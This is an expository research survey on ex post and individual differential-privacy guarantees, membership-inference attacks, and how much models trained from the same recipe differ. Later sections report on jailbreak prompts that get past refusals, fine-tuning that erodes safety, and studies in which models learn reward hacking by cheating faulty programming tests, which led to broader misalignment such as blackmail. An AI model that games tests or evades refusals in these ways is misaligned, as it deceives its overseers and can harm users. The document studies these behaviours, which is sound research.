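Lyu and Steinke (2025), in the blog post *Differentially Private Algorithms that Never Fail*, calculate how much eliminating failures of usefulness, such as a model with too much error, weakens the privacy guarantee. Let $\beta$ be the largest chance of failure on any dataset. If the test for failure uses the private data directly, they add $\beta$ to $\delta$. This seems slightly too optimistic, because an output may pass on one dataset and fail on its neighbour. Allowing for this raises the added term to $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\beta$. In either case, the method is sensible only if failures are extremely rare.

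The second method adds noise to the test, so that the test is private too, and repeats the run until the noisy score is good enough. This can remove even frequent failures, but it roughly doubles the combined epsilon of the run and the test. The method also requires a proven limit on the failure rate for every possible dataset, so a developer who has only observed that training usually works cannot use it to obtain a guarantee.

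Lyu and Steinke stress that privacy failures are much harder to fix than failures of usefulness. Their noisy test requires a score that changes little when one record changes. The privacy loss of Alice's record does not qualify, because it is undefined when her record is absent. The developer's reason for retraining also makes no difference to the accounting, so a company that retrains until a model passes a safety test on public prompts has to count those repetitions like any others.

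Increasing the noise before the run is a far more effective way to avoid unlucky draws, and it doesn't require anyone to inspect the result. In the Gaussian example, doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers the chance of a loss above 3 from 0.62% to about 4.5 in a billion.

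## The privacy loss of one person in one model

The epsilon a developer states before training must hold for every possible dataset, every person in it and, apart from what delta allows, every output. The deployed model is one output from one dataset, so the loss for an actual person may be far below the stated bound.

Suppose a charity publishes the total of its members' donations. It counts at most 10 dollars per member and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. A member who gave 10 dollars or more shifts the total by one standard deviation of the noise. This is the earlier example with $\mu=1$, in which 31% of draws give a loss above 1. Alice gave 2 dollars, so her $\mu$ is 0.2, and only about one draw in two million gives her a loss above 1. If the noise in the published total was +5, her actual loss is 0.12.

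Several definitions lie between the general bound and that single number. They differ in what they hold fixed:

| Definition | Dataset | Person | Randomness of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DP | Worst case | Worst case | All runs |
| Individual DP | Worst case | Actual | All runs |
| Per-instance DP | Actual | Actual | All runs |
| Output-specific DP | Any | Actual | Recorded path, fresh noise at each step |
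| Ex post per-instance DP | Actual | Actual | Actual output |

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) defines *per-instance DP*, which requires the usual differential privacy inequality to hold for one fixed dataset and one fixed person. The ordinary epsilon is the largest per-instance epsilon over all datasets and people. In Wang's illustration, an algorithm with an ordinary epsilon of 10 has an epsilon of 0.1 on a particular dataset.

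Alice's loss in the charity example does not depend on the other donors, but with most fitted models other people's data matter. For linear regression with suitably shaped noise, Wang shows that one person shifts the result by an amount proportional to

$$|y-x\cdot\hat\theta_{-}|\,\sqrt{h}.$$

The first factor is the error in predicting the person's outcome $y$ from their characteristics $x$ with a model fitted to everyone else. The second contains the *leverage* $h$, which measures how unusual those characteristics are in the dataset. So people lose little privacy if they resemble others and the model fitted to everyone else predicts their outcome well. In a simulated dataset, the people in the data had epsilons less than a tenth of the ordinary epsilon.

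The ordinary epsilon also protects people who are not in the data, and Wang doubts that this always matters. If a statistician publishes a township's average income with modest noise, anyone can infer that the richest person on earth does not live there, but that person would hardly consider this a breach of privacy.

### Keeping an account for each person

In DP-SGD, the effect of a training example on a step depends on the length of its clipped gradient. Standard accounting assumes that every gradient has the maximum length $C$. If a sequence's gradients always had length $C/2$, its typical privacy loss would be 3.7 times smaller by the earlier rough calculation for VaultGemma, and if they always had length $C/10$, it would be 22 times smaller.

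The standard theorem for adding privacy losses does not apply to losses computed from the actual gradient lengths. It requires every loss to be fixed in advance, but the lengths depend on the current model, which is itself a random result of the earlier steps. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) proves that Rényi losses can still simply be added if the total stays within a fixed budget in every possible run. Its filter enforces this by tracking each person's total and leaving the person out of any step that would exceed the budget. People with small gradients can therefore take part in more steps, but everyone has the same formal guarantee. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a drawback, the model forgets what it learned from people who drop out, and its overall quality falls sharply.

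Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave the training unchanged and only measure it:

1. At regular intervals, compute the gradient of every training example at the current model, and record its length, capped at $C$.
2. At every step, use the latest recorded length, the sampling probability and the noise level to calculate the example's Rényi cost $\rho_t$ at some order $\alpha$.
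3. Add this cost to the example's running total $R$.
4. After the last step, convert the total into an individual epsilon, $\varepsilon_i=R+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}$.

Updating the lengths only at intervals, as in the first step, saves much computation but makes the figures estimates. Yu and colleagues checked them against exact calculations for 1,000 random examples, and the correlation was above 0.99 even when they updated the lengths only once every two passes through the data. They also round each length to a multiple of $0.01C$, which leaves at most 100 different privacy losses to calculate. On one dataset, the rounding cut the calculation from over seven hours to under three seconds.

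### What an individual epsilon is conditioned on

Yu and colleagues call their guarantee *output-specific DP*. It fixes the sequence of models the run passed through, up to the last step, and requires the DP inequality only for outputs on that path. Read literally, this requires almost nothing. With Gaussian noise, any exact sequence of models has probability 0 with or without Alice's record, so the inequality holds for every epsilon. They actually calculate an ordinary DP guarantee for an imaginary procedure that starts each step from the model the real run had reached but uses a fresh batch and fresh noise.

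In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) similarly object that the guarantee would hold only if the intermediate models were not random, but in DP-SGD they are random.

The individual epsilon does nonetheless limit the loss in real runs. An inequality in Feldman and Zrnic's proof implies that, for an order $\alpha$ chosen in advance and exact gradient lengths,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{(\alpha-1)(L-R)}\bigr]\le 1,$$

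where $L$ is the person's privacy loss for the whole sequence of models and $R$ is the total from the third step. This has the same form as the ex post Rényi bound in the previous section. By Markov's inequality, $L$ exceeds the individual epsilon in at most a fraction delta of runs. But these failures could be concentrated in the runs with low epsilons, so delta is not the chance of failure given that Alice's epsilon came out low.

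Thudi and colleagues' own method gives a per-instance guarantee, which covers all the paths that training might take. They train several models on the same data, estimate a person's privacy loss at each step in each run, and combine the losses in an average that gives large ones extra weight. Lighter weighting raises the Rényi order that the calculation needs, which increases the estimated loss at the early steps, but heavier weighting brings the result closer to the worst case. For a run of $n$ steps, they take an average of the $3n$-th power, which keeps the order from more than doubling.

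In tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they estimated these averages from ten runs. The first few steps added more privacy loss than under standard accounting, but later steps added progressively less. For some examples, the guarantee improved by more than a factor of ten.

The two methods can give quite different epsilons for the same person. Suppose a training recipe learns Alice's photograph early in half of all runs and never learns it in the other half. The method of Yu and colleagues would give her a low epsilon after a run that learned the photograph early and a high one after a run that never learned it. The method of Thudi and colleagues would give her a single epsilon before the run, determined largely by the runs that never learn the photograph. Someone assessing a deployed model may prefer the epsilon for the run that produced it, though this is available only after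 training.

### Who gets the weaker protection

Yu and colleagues applied their method to MNIST, to CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and to UTKFace, a collection of about 15,000 photographs of faces. With delta at one in 100,000, the results for the first two were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated epsilon | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Individual epsilon, 10th percentile | 0.24 | 2.7 |
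| Individual epsilon, median | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| Individual epsilon, 90th percentile | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Share of examples at the stated epsilon | About 3% | About 35% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest individual epsilon was 1.0, and most examples were only modestly below the stated bound. For predicting gender from faces in UTKFace, individual epsilons ranged from 0.1 to 4.5. On easy tasks, most examples have epsilons far below the stated bound because their gradients shrink quickly once the model has learned them.

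The spread also depends on the clipping limit. In a test with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, nearly 70% of examples reached the stated epsilon under a very low limit, and only about 2% did under a limit 15 times higher. But a higher limit requires more noise to keep the same stated epsilon.

Examples that the model fits poorly have weaker protection. On every dataset, the correlation between an example's epsilon and the logarithm of its final training error was above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the average epsilon was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. In the gender task, it was 35% higher for Asian faces, which had the lowest accuracy, than for Indian faces, which had the highest. Thudi and colleagues also found lower privacy losses for correctly classified examples, especially late in training. Wang's regression formula offers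 a possible reason, because in it a person's data affect the result more when a model trained without that person would mispredict them.

A common remedy for unequal accuracy is to give more weight to examples from a poorly served group. This would increase those examples' influence on the model, and Yu and colleagues warn that it would widen the gap in privacy.

Part of the gap between individual and stated epsilons may exist because the stated ones are higher than necessary. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) reports a new Rényi calculation that lowers the worst-case epsilon in most of the settings it covers, particularly for long runs. The exceptions are mainly short runs and runs with a noise multiplier of 1, the lowest value tried. VaultGemma's multiplier is lower still, at 0.614, so these results give no reason to expect a lower epsilon for it.

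### How a reported loss can reveal other people's data

A person might reasonably ask the developer for their actual privacy loss. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, call a bound on the size of this loss *ex post per-instance DP* and show that disclosing the loss itself can undo everyone else's protection.

Their example is a count with Gaussian noise. The true count $Q$ is secret, and the noisy result $o$ is public. An outsider knows that she is not in the data and that her record would have raised the count by one. The size of her privacy loss is

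$$\varepsilon=\frac{|o-Q-\tfrac12|}{\sigma^2}.$$

She knows $o$ and $\sigma$. If the agency also discloses her loss, $Q$ is the only unknown, and solving for it gives

$$Q=o-\tfrac12\pm\sigma^2\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the true count is 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the published result is 1,003.2. Her loss is then 0.027, which is small, but together with the published result it narrows the true count to either 1,000 or 1,005.4. Since a count must be a whole number, she learns the exact figure that the noise was supposed to hide. Rounding her loss to 0.03 would hardly help, since that leaves only 1,000 and 1,006.

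The leak arises because her loss depends on the noise in this particular draw, and anyone who can work out the noise can subtract it. Wang's per-instance epsilons do not depend on the draw but do depend on the whole dataset, so Wang treats them as a certificate for the data holder that even the people in the dataset should not see.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a developer can tell each person their own individual epsilon without additional privacy loss for others. The two positions are compatible because they concern different numbers. An individual epsilon depends only on the sequence of models and the person's own record. The DP guarantee for training already covers that sequence, so for everyone else the calculation counts as post-processing. Anyone the person showed their epsilon to, such as an insurer, would still learn something about that person's record.

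### Publishing an estimate of the loss

Redberg and Wang developed a safe way to report the loss for *objective perturbation*. This method adds a random linear term to the function that training minimises and then finds the minimum. It applies to models such as logistic regression, where that function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The loss for one person combines their leverage, the length of their gradient, and how closely the noise aligned with that gradient. Given the released model, each person can compute their own gradient, so only the leverage and the alignment depend on other people's data.

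The version that uses no privacy budget replaces the leverage and the alignment with general upper limits. A penalty on large weights, which the method already needs, limits the leverage. Gaussian noise rarely lines up strongly with a given direction, so the alignment has a limit that holds with high probability. The developer can then publish a formula into which people enter their own data, whether or not they are in the dataset. This stays safe even if many people pool their answers. However, the formula is less precise. With a failure probability of one in a million, it has to allow for an alignment of about 5 standard deviations, when the actual alignment is usually below 2.

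The other version uses part of the privacy budget for noisy measurements of the leverage and the alignment. Redberg and Wang tested it on records of 30,000 credit card clients, with a total epsilon of 1. They used 0.2 to train the model, 0.7 to measure the alignment and 0.1 to measure the leverage. The reports came much closer to the true losses, but a model trained with an epsilon of 0.2 is less accurate than one trained with the full 1. When they used 0.8 for training instead, only 0.2 remained for the measurements, and the reports were no better than those from the version that uses no extra budget. They generally recommend that version for logistic regression and similar models.

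Neither version covers neural networks, because the derivation relies on convexity.

### Uses of individual figures

If a developer calculates individual epsilons in private and then releases the model unchanged, the original guarantee still holds. Thudi and colleagues call this an internal audit. For VaultGemma, auditing a random sample of 1,000 sequences would have added only about 0.2% to the number of gradients that training had to compute.

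The guarantee no longer applies automatically if the results influence what the developer releases. For instance, if a developer drops the examples with the highest epsilons and trains again, the new model also depends on the private data through the audit, and the privacy accounting has to include that dependence. The same caution applies to Yu and colleagues' suggestion that a trusted developer use the figures to decide which groups to collect more data from.

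Noisy summaries are a safer basis for such decisions, and the developer can also publish them. Yu and colleagues released the average and several percentiles of the individual epsilons with an additional epsilon of only 0.1. On MNIST, the true average was 0.686 and the published one was 0.681. The developer can also tell each person their own epsilon, but Yu and colleagues warn that people with high epsilons may then ask more often for their data to be deleted, which can weaken the protection of those who remain.

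A developer can discover that a particular person's privacy loss is low but cannot promise it in advance. Nobody knows before training how long Alice's gradients will be, because they depend on everyone's data and on the path training takes. The promise would have to hold on every path, including those on which the model never learns her record. Adjusting the noise to her expected privacy loss does not solve this because, as Wang points out, it creates a different algorithm with different privacy losses.

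The developer can promise Alice a lower epsilon by setting a lower clipping limit for her record or giving it a smaller chance of entering each batch. Kaiser and colleagues found a weakness in the second approach. If many people choose strict privacy, training uses their records less often and has to use other people's more often to keep the batches the same size. Everyone's promised epsilon and delta still hold, but each pair is only one point on a person's privacy curve, and other people's choices can make the rest of Alice's curve worse. Participants can coordinate their choices to exploit this against a target, and such attacks made 62% of the targeted people easier to detect in the training data. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to each person's guarantee to limit how much extra risk there can be on the rest of the curve.

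## How much models from the same training recipe differ

A guarantee about a training recipe would describe the deployed model well if every run of the recipe produced nearly the same model. Researchers have run the same recipe many times and compared the resulting models. In privacy tests, overall results are steady from run to run, but results for individual examples vary. In safety tests, even the overall results can differ.

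Differential privacy allows training runs to differ from one another. Widely spread outputs even make the guarantee easier to achieve, and DP-SGD adds variation between runs by design.

### 127 copies of one language model

One of the strongest membership inference tests is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which works as follows.

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a large pool of texts, so that each text is in the training data of about half of them.
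2. For each text, measure how well the reference models predict it, and fit one distribution to the models trained with the text and another to those trained without it.
3. Measure how well the target model predicts the text, and calculate how much likelier that score is under the first distribution than under the second.
4. Flag the text as a training example if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

The logarithm of the ratio estimates a privacy loss, namely the loss for someone who reduces the whole model to this one score.

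In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million parameters. They trained every copy on the same set of about 500,000 texts and changed only the seed that sets the order of the batches. They then applied LiRA to each copy, using the same 128 reference models every time.

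The attack's overall success hardly varied. Its AUC was 0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5.

Decisions about single texts were much less stable. Hayes and colleagues set each copy's threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 2% of the texts outside the training data. For 18.4% of the training texts, the attack flagged the text in between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies, which is statistically indistinguishable from flipping a coin for each copy. Under a looser criterion of roughly 35 to 92 copies, the share was 39.8%. Only 0.03% of the texts outside the training data met the first criterion and 0.2% met the looser one, because the threshold keeps most of these texts unflagged in every copy.

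Batch order probably explains part of this. Hayes and colleagues found that, in a smaller model, texts seen late in training tended to be easier to detect, while the model had partly forgotten earlier ones. A new seed can move a text from the end of training to the beginning.

An attacker has only one model, so they cannot measure this instability. Hayes and colleagues present it as a diagnostic. They argue that when the attack flags a text in only about half of runs, a correct flag does not show reliable knowledge, because an equally plausible run would have given the opposite answer. This seems to understate how informative a flag can be. Suppose the attack flags a text in half of the runs that include it and in 2% of the runs that do not. A flag then multiplies the odds that the text was in the training data by 25, and no flag roughly halves them. For someone who sees only the attack's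 decision, the privacy loss is 3.2 in half of the runs that include the text and −0.7 in the other half.

The factor of 25 may be too high for many texts, because the 2% is an average and some texts produce more false alarms than others. But unstable decisions were so rare outside the training data that a flag on a coin-flip text is probably still good evidence, though whether the deployed model produces that flag depends on the seed.

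### Which examples are most exposed

A developer might want to find the most exposed training examples and protect them. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested whether repeating this search finds the same examples. They repeated the experiment 12 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using different seeds and 256 models each time. They counted an image as vulnerable if the attack correctly identified it as training data for at least one of the models trained on it.

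They measured agreement as the number of images selected in every repetition, divided by the number selected in at least one. They also ranked all the images by how much LiRA's scores differed between models trained with and without each image.

| Images selected | Agreement over 2 repetitions | Agreement over 12 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.001% | 49.8% | 7.6% |
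| Flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 52.1% | 15.2% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 50.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 10% of the ranking | 71.6% | 33.5% |

Part of the fall from 2 to 12 repetitions is arithmetic, since an image with a 90% chance of selection each time has only a 28% chance of being selected all 12 times. The measure is also sensitive to small movements around the cutoff. When an image dropped out of the top 1%, it landed within the next two percentage points of the ranking in 70% of cases and within the next five in 90%. The rankings of all 50,000 images had an average correlation of 0.835 between repetitions.

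The broad ordering of images by exposure therefore depends mostly on the recipe and the data, but the exact list of worst cases varies between models trained with the same recipe and data. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that a developer who can run only one repetition should select a larger group from the ranking instead of relying on a strict threshold.

Their results also indicate how much an attack's success depends on the model it targets. They treated each model in turn as the target and set the threshold using only the others, as a real attacker would have to. With models trained to avoid overfitting, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. If one candidate image in a hundred had been in the training data, an average of 67% of the flagged images would have been correctly identified, with a standard deviation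 of 35 percentage points between targets. The attacker would not know whether the flags were reliable for a particular target. These targets differed in their training images as well as their seeds, so the seeds account for only part of the spread.

### Variation that comes from the attack

Most membership inference attacks involve training additional models, so their results also depend on random seeds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, built three versions of one attack from the same data with different seeds and used them on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 10%, each version detected many training images that the others missed. When an attack's decision about an image changes between runs, the cause can therefore be the attack's own randomness, even if the target model leaks the same information.

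Hayes and colleagues avoided this by using one set of reference models throughout, so their unstable decisions come from differences between the 127 copies. But they only measured leakage that LiRA can detect. Wang and colleagues found little overlap between the images that three different methods detected. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, combining several methods and several versions of each detected five times as many training images as the best single attack. An example that one attack detects in only half of all runs may therefore be detectable in every run by a better attack.

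In one of their models, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between LiRA's success on a text and how easily the model could be made to continue that text word for word. Unstable membership decisions therefore do not imply that verbatim memorization is unstable.

### Models trained with differential privacy

The 127 copies and the CIFAR-10 models were trained without DP noise. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 language models with DP-SGD, which adds this noise. They used many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. For each combination, they adjusted the noise to give the same epsilon and delta, then measured how much sensitive information the model had memorized.

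Recipes with identical guarantees produced very different models. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained on profiles of fictional authors at an epsilon of 8. With some settings, the model could name the genre of more than 80% of the authors, and with others it could do so for very few. The high figure does not violate the guarantee, because the training data contained several paraphrases of each profile and the guarantee protects only one training example at a time. The differences grew with the size of the model and with epsilon.

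The seed mattered much less than the settings, which is reassuring for a developer who wants to use memorization measured in one run to predict what another run of the same recipe would do. But the scores are averages over many secrets, and an average can stay the same while different secrets leak in each run, as the stable AUC of the 127 copies shows. Hu and colleagues also warn regulators that even if an epsilon proved safe enough with one recipe, a lower epsilon may not be safe with another.

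DP noise also makes a model's ordinary predictions less consistent. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) finds that models trained with the same privacy guarantee disagree about the same input more often when that guarantee is stronger, and that the disagreement affects some people and demographic groups more than others. If a bank used such a model to assess loans, some applicants' results would depend on the noise drawn during training. The paper recommends that developers measure this disagreement before using a model for decisions about individuals, and derives how many times they would have to retrain it to get a reliable estimate.

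### Which harmful requests a model fails to refuse

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, usually in post-training, the stage after the much longer pretraining on general text, but no model refuses perfectly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models trained the same way fail on the same prompts.

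They started from 75 published models with a billion parameters each, which came from 25 recipes with different pretraining data and three pretraining runs per recipe. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 prompts designed to get around its refusals, 20 times per prompt, and an automatic classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave every model a failure rate for every prompt. Chang and colleagues calculated how closely these rates correlated between pairs of models, after correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers:

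| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same recipe and pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| The safety training only, with different pretraining data | 0.779 |

When two models share a pretraining run, one model's failure rates explain about 97% of the variation in the other's. This drops to 66% for separate runs of the same recipe and to 61% with different data, so most of the drop comes from the new run rather than the new data. The three cases ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

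The figure for a shared seed comes from one recipe, for which Chang and colleagues repeated a published run twice from its original seed. The new models resembled the original, and each other, only slightly more than models from different seeds did. Even on the same hardware, tiny rounding differences were apparently enough to make training produce a different model. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, did not make models detectably more alike. These results also complicate the idea that a developer could calculate privacy losses after training by repeating a run from its saved seeds, because a repeat that didn't reproduce every rounding step would yield a different model with different losses.

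The differences between runs are smaller for the most effective prompts. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts on which a model failed most often and tried them on a model from another run of the same recipe, which failed on them only about 7% less often. But the pattern over all prompts is distinctive enough that, using 50 random prompts, they could match a model to the other model from its pretraining run, out of 75 candidates, 98% of the time.

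*How often* a model fails overall depends more on the recipe. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average failure rates to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in the safety training. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. A single model's average failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as recipes typically differed from each other. Comparing two recipes using one model from each put the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time.

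The classifier missed many refusals, so it estimated the average failure rate at 53%, while an audit of its judgements estimated 28%. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run again agreed more closely than models from separate runs, but the size of the gap is much less certain because the sample is small.

A developer who repeats only the safety training will get a model with most of the old model's weak points. Pretraining again from scratch replaces some of them with new ones, so the old model's test results are only a rough guide to the new model.

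### Seeds in fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much this weakening depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled.

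Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every combination, regardless of the seed, but the seed affected how much less safe they became. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by its *temperature*, so even a fixed model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that such decisions flip within a single model at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% at a temperature of 0, where the choice of words is meant to be deterministic. Fraser and colleagues also tested their models at a temperature of 0 to isolate the effect of the training seed, and the models still differed.

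Seeds can matter more in very small models. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters that was trained with three seeds on identical data. On one test, the three resulting models failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials. Chance in the trials alone would very rarely produce a spread this wide. The differences between seeds were as large as those between recipes, and the developers decided to train three models for every change they wanted to evaluate.

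### When misaligned behaviour appears

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Small random differences can lead to very different models, because training can only reinforce behaviour the model has tried.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, rewarded models for giving dangerous advice in order to test ways of containing the behaviour. In runs with the same recipe but different seeds, the behaviour began to rise several hundred steps apart, and in some runs it never rose sharply within the 2,000 steps of training. The average over runs rises smoothly because it combines models that have already changed with models that have not, but no single run follows that curve. By contrast, the models' ability to follow formatting instructions, which some of the runs also rewarded, improved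 steadily in every run, so the average was representative of individual runs.

One tested method, *inoculation prompting*, explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model associates it with that request and behaves normally otherwise. In at least one run of the simpler task, the dangerous advice spread to ordinary conversations anyway. A developer who trained only once could have seen the method work or fail, and drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

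In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with faulty tests that it could cheat, then checked whether it also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where it could blackmail someone. Some runs never learned to cheat, and misalignment increased only in the runs that did.

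Among the runs that learned to cheat, the misalignment score ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the wider misalignment by first training the model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. This made the misalignment worse, with scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.55.

The two ranges do not overlap, but they come from only five runs and four runs. Nine scores can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so even a perfect separation has a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.8%, if the preparation has no effect. Jose and Stastny report this figure alongside error bars based on the individual test results, which they warn can understate the variation between runs. Thousands of answers can show very precisely how five models behave, but those models are still only five draws from the recipe.

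### Larger models and rarer outcomes

The studies that repeated pretraining used models of at most about a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Cost is the main obstacle to repeating pretraining with larger models. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning experiments used much larger models but compared runs that started from the same pretrained weights, so they leave out the differences between pretraining runs, which had the largest effect on *which* prompts a model fails to refuse.

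Results from small models are hard to extrapolate to larger ones. Hayes and colleagues found that membership decisions were less stable at 302 million parameters than at 140 million. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a new pretraining run reduced the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, with no clear trend. Google tested memorization only in the one VaultGemma model it released, so the test doesn't show how much other runs would differ.

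Repeated training also reveals little about rare outcomes. If a recipe produced a disastrous model once in a hundred runs, there would be a 28% chance of seeing none in 127 runs. VaultGemma's delta of $1.1\times10^{-10}$ limits events so rare that no feasible number of runs could check it. Trusting it therefore depends on the mathematics of the noise and on confidence that the software implements it correctly.

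## From the average over models to the model drawn, in learning theory

Learning theory studies how often a trained model will be wrong on new data. Many of its guarantees are averages over the models that training might have produced, so, like privacy guarantees, they describe the training procedure rather than the particular model deployed. Two branches of the field, PAC-Bayes theory and conformal prediction, have theorems that extend such guarantees to the deployed model.

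In learning theory, unlike in differential privacy, the training data are usually a random sample too. A draw can therefore be unlucky because of the seed, unrepresentative data, or both.

### Averages over a learned distribution

Let $R(\theta)$ be the unknown error rate of a model $\theta$ on new inputs, and $r(\theta)$ its error rate on the $n$ training examples. If someone fixes a model before seeing the data, the two rates will probably be close. They may not be close for a trained model, because training uses those same examples to choose a model with small $r$.

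*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") correct for this by measuring how far training has moved from a starting point. The starting point is a distribution $\pi$ over models, called the prior, which the developer chooses without looking at the data. Training then produces another distribution $\rho$, the posterior. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, begins with a version due to Olivier Catoni. For any $\lambda>0$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the training data,

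$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[R(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[r(\theta)]+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\beta}{\lambda}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ is the average of $\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}$ over models drawn from $\rho$.

This guarantee limits the average error over models, which suits a system that draws a new model for every input. Few people want such a system. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient needs one reproducible answer. A developer who draws one model and deploys it gets that model's error rate, which may be higher than the average.

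Markov's inequality gives a first limit on how bad it can be:

$$\Pr[R(\theta)\ge a]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(\theta)]}{a}.$$

An average error rate of 5% therefore allows up to a 10% chance of a model that is wrong at least half the time. A training recipe reaches this limit if it produces a perfect model nine times in ten and otherwise one that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions. At 95% confidence, the inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%, which is true of any model.

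The developer could avoid the draw by deploying all the models and taking a vote weighted by $\rho$. The vote is wrong on an input only if models with at least half the total weight are wrong on it, so its error rate is at most twice the average, or 10% here. This guarantee applies to one fixed predictor, but the factor of two is often far too high because it doesn't account for how the models' different mistakes cancel out.

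### A bound for the model drawn

In 2007 Catoni, and separately Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret, published bounds that apply to a single model drawn from $\rho$. Researchers call them *disintegrated* bounds, because they take the average apart. Alquier proves one in a few steps:

1. For any fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of $e^{\lambda(R(\theta)-r(\theta))}$ over possible training sets to at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$.
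2. The prior does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds if we also average over models drawn from $\pi$.
3. To switch from models drawn from $\pi$ to models drawn from $\rho$, weight each one by $\pi(\theta)/\rho(\theta)$. This gives
$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[e^{\lambda(R(\theta)-r(\theta))-\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}-\frac{\lambda^2}{8n}}\Bigr]\le1,$$
where the average covers both the training data and the draw.
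4. By Markov's inequality, the quantity inside the brackets exceeds $1/\beta$ with probability at most $\beta$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

The result is that, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the data and the draw together,

$$R(\theta)\le r(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}+\ln\frac1\beta}{\lambda}.$$

This bound uses the error rates of the model drawn and $\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}$, rather than their averages. The log ratio measures how much more likely training made that model than the prior did. It has the same form as a privacy loss, with the prior in place of the output distribution on a neighbouring dataset, and step 3 resembles the inequality behind ex post Rényi bounds.

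Suppose $n$ is 10,000, $\lambda$ is 2,000 and $\beta$ is 5%. If the term for the drawn model is 50, its true error rate is at most 5.2 percentage points above its training error. If the term is 80, the margin is 6.7 points. A developer can know this margin only after the draw, so the bound is ex post.

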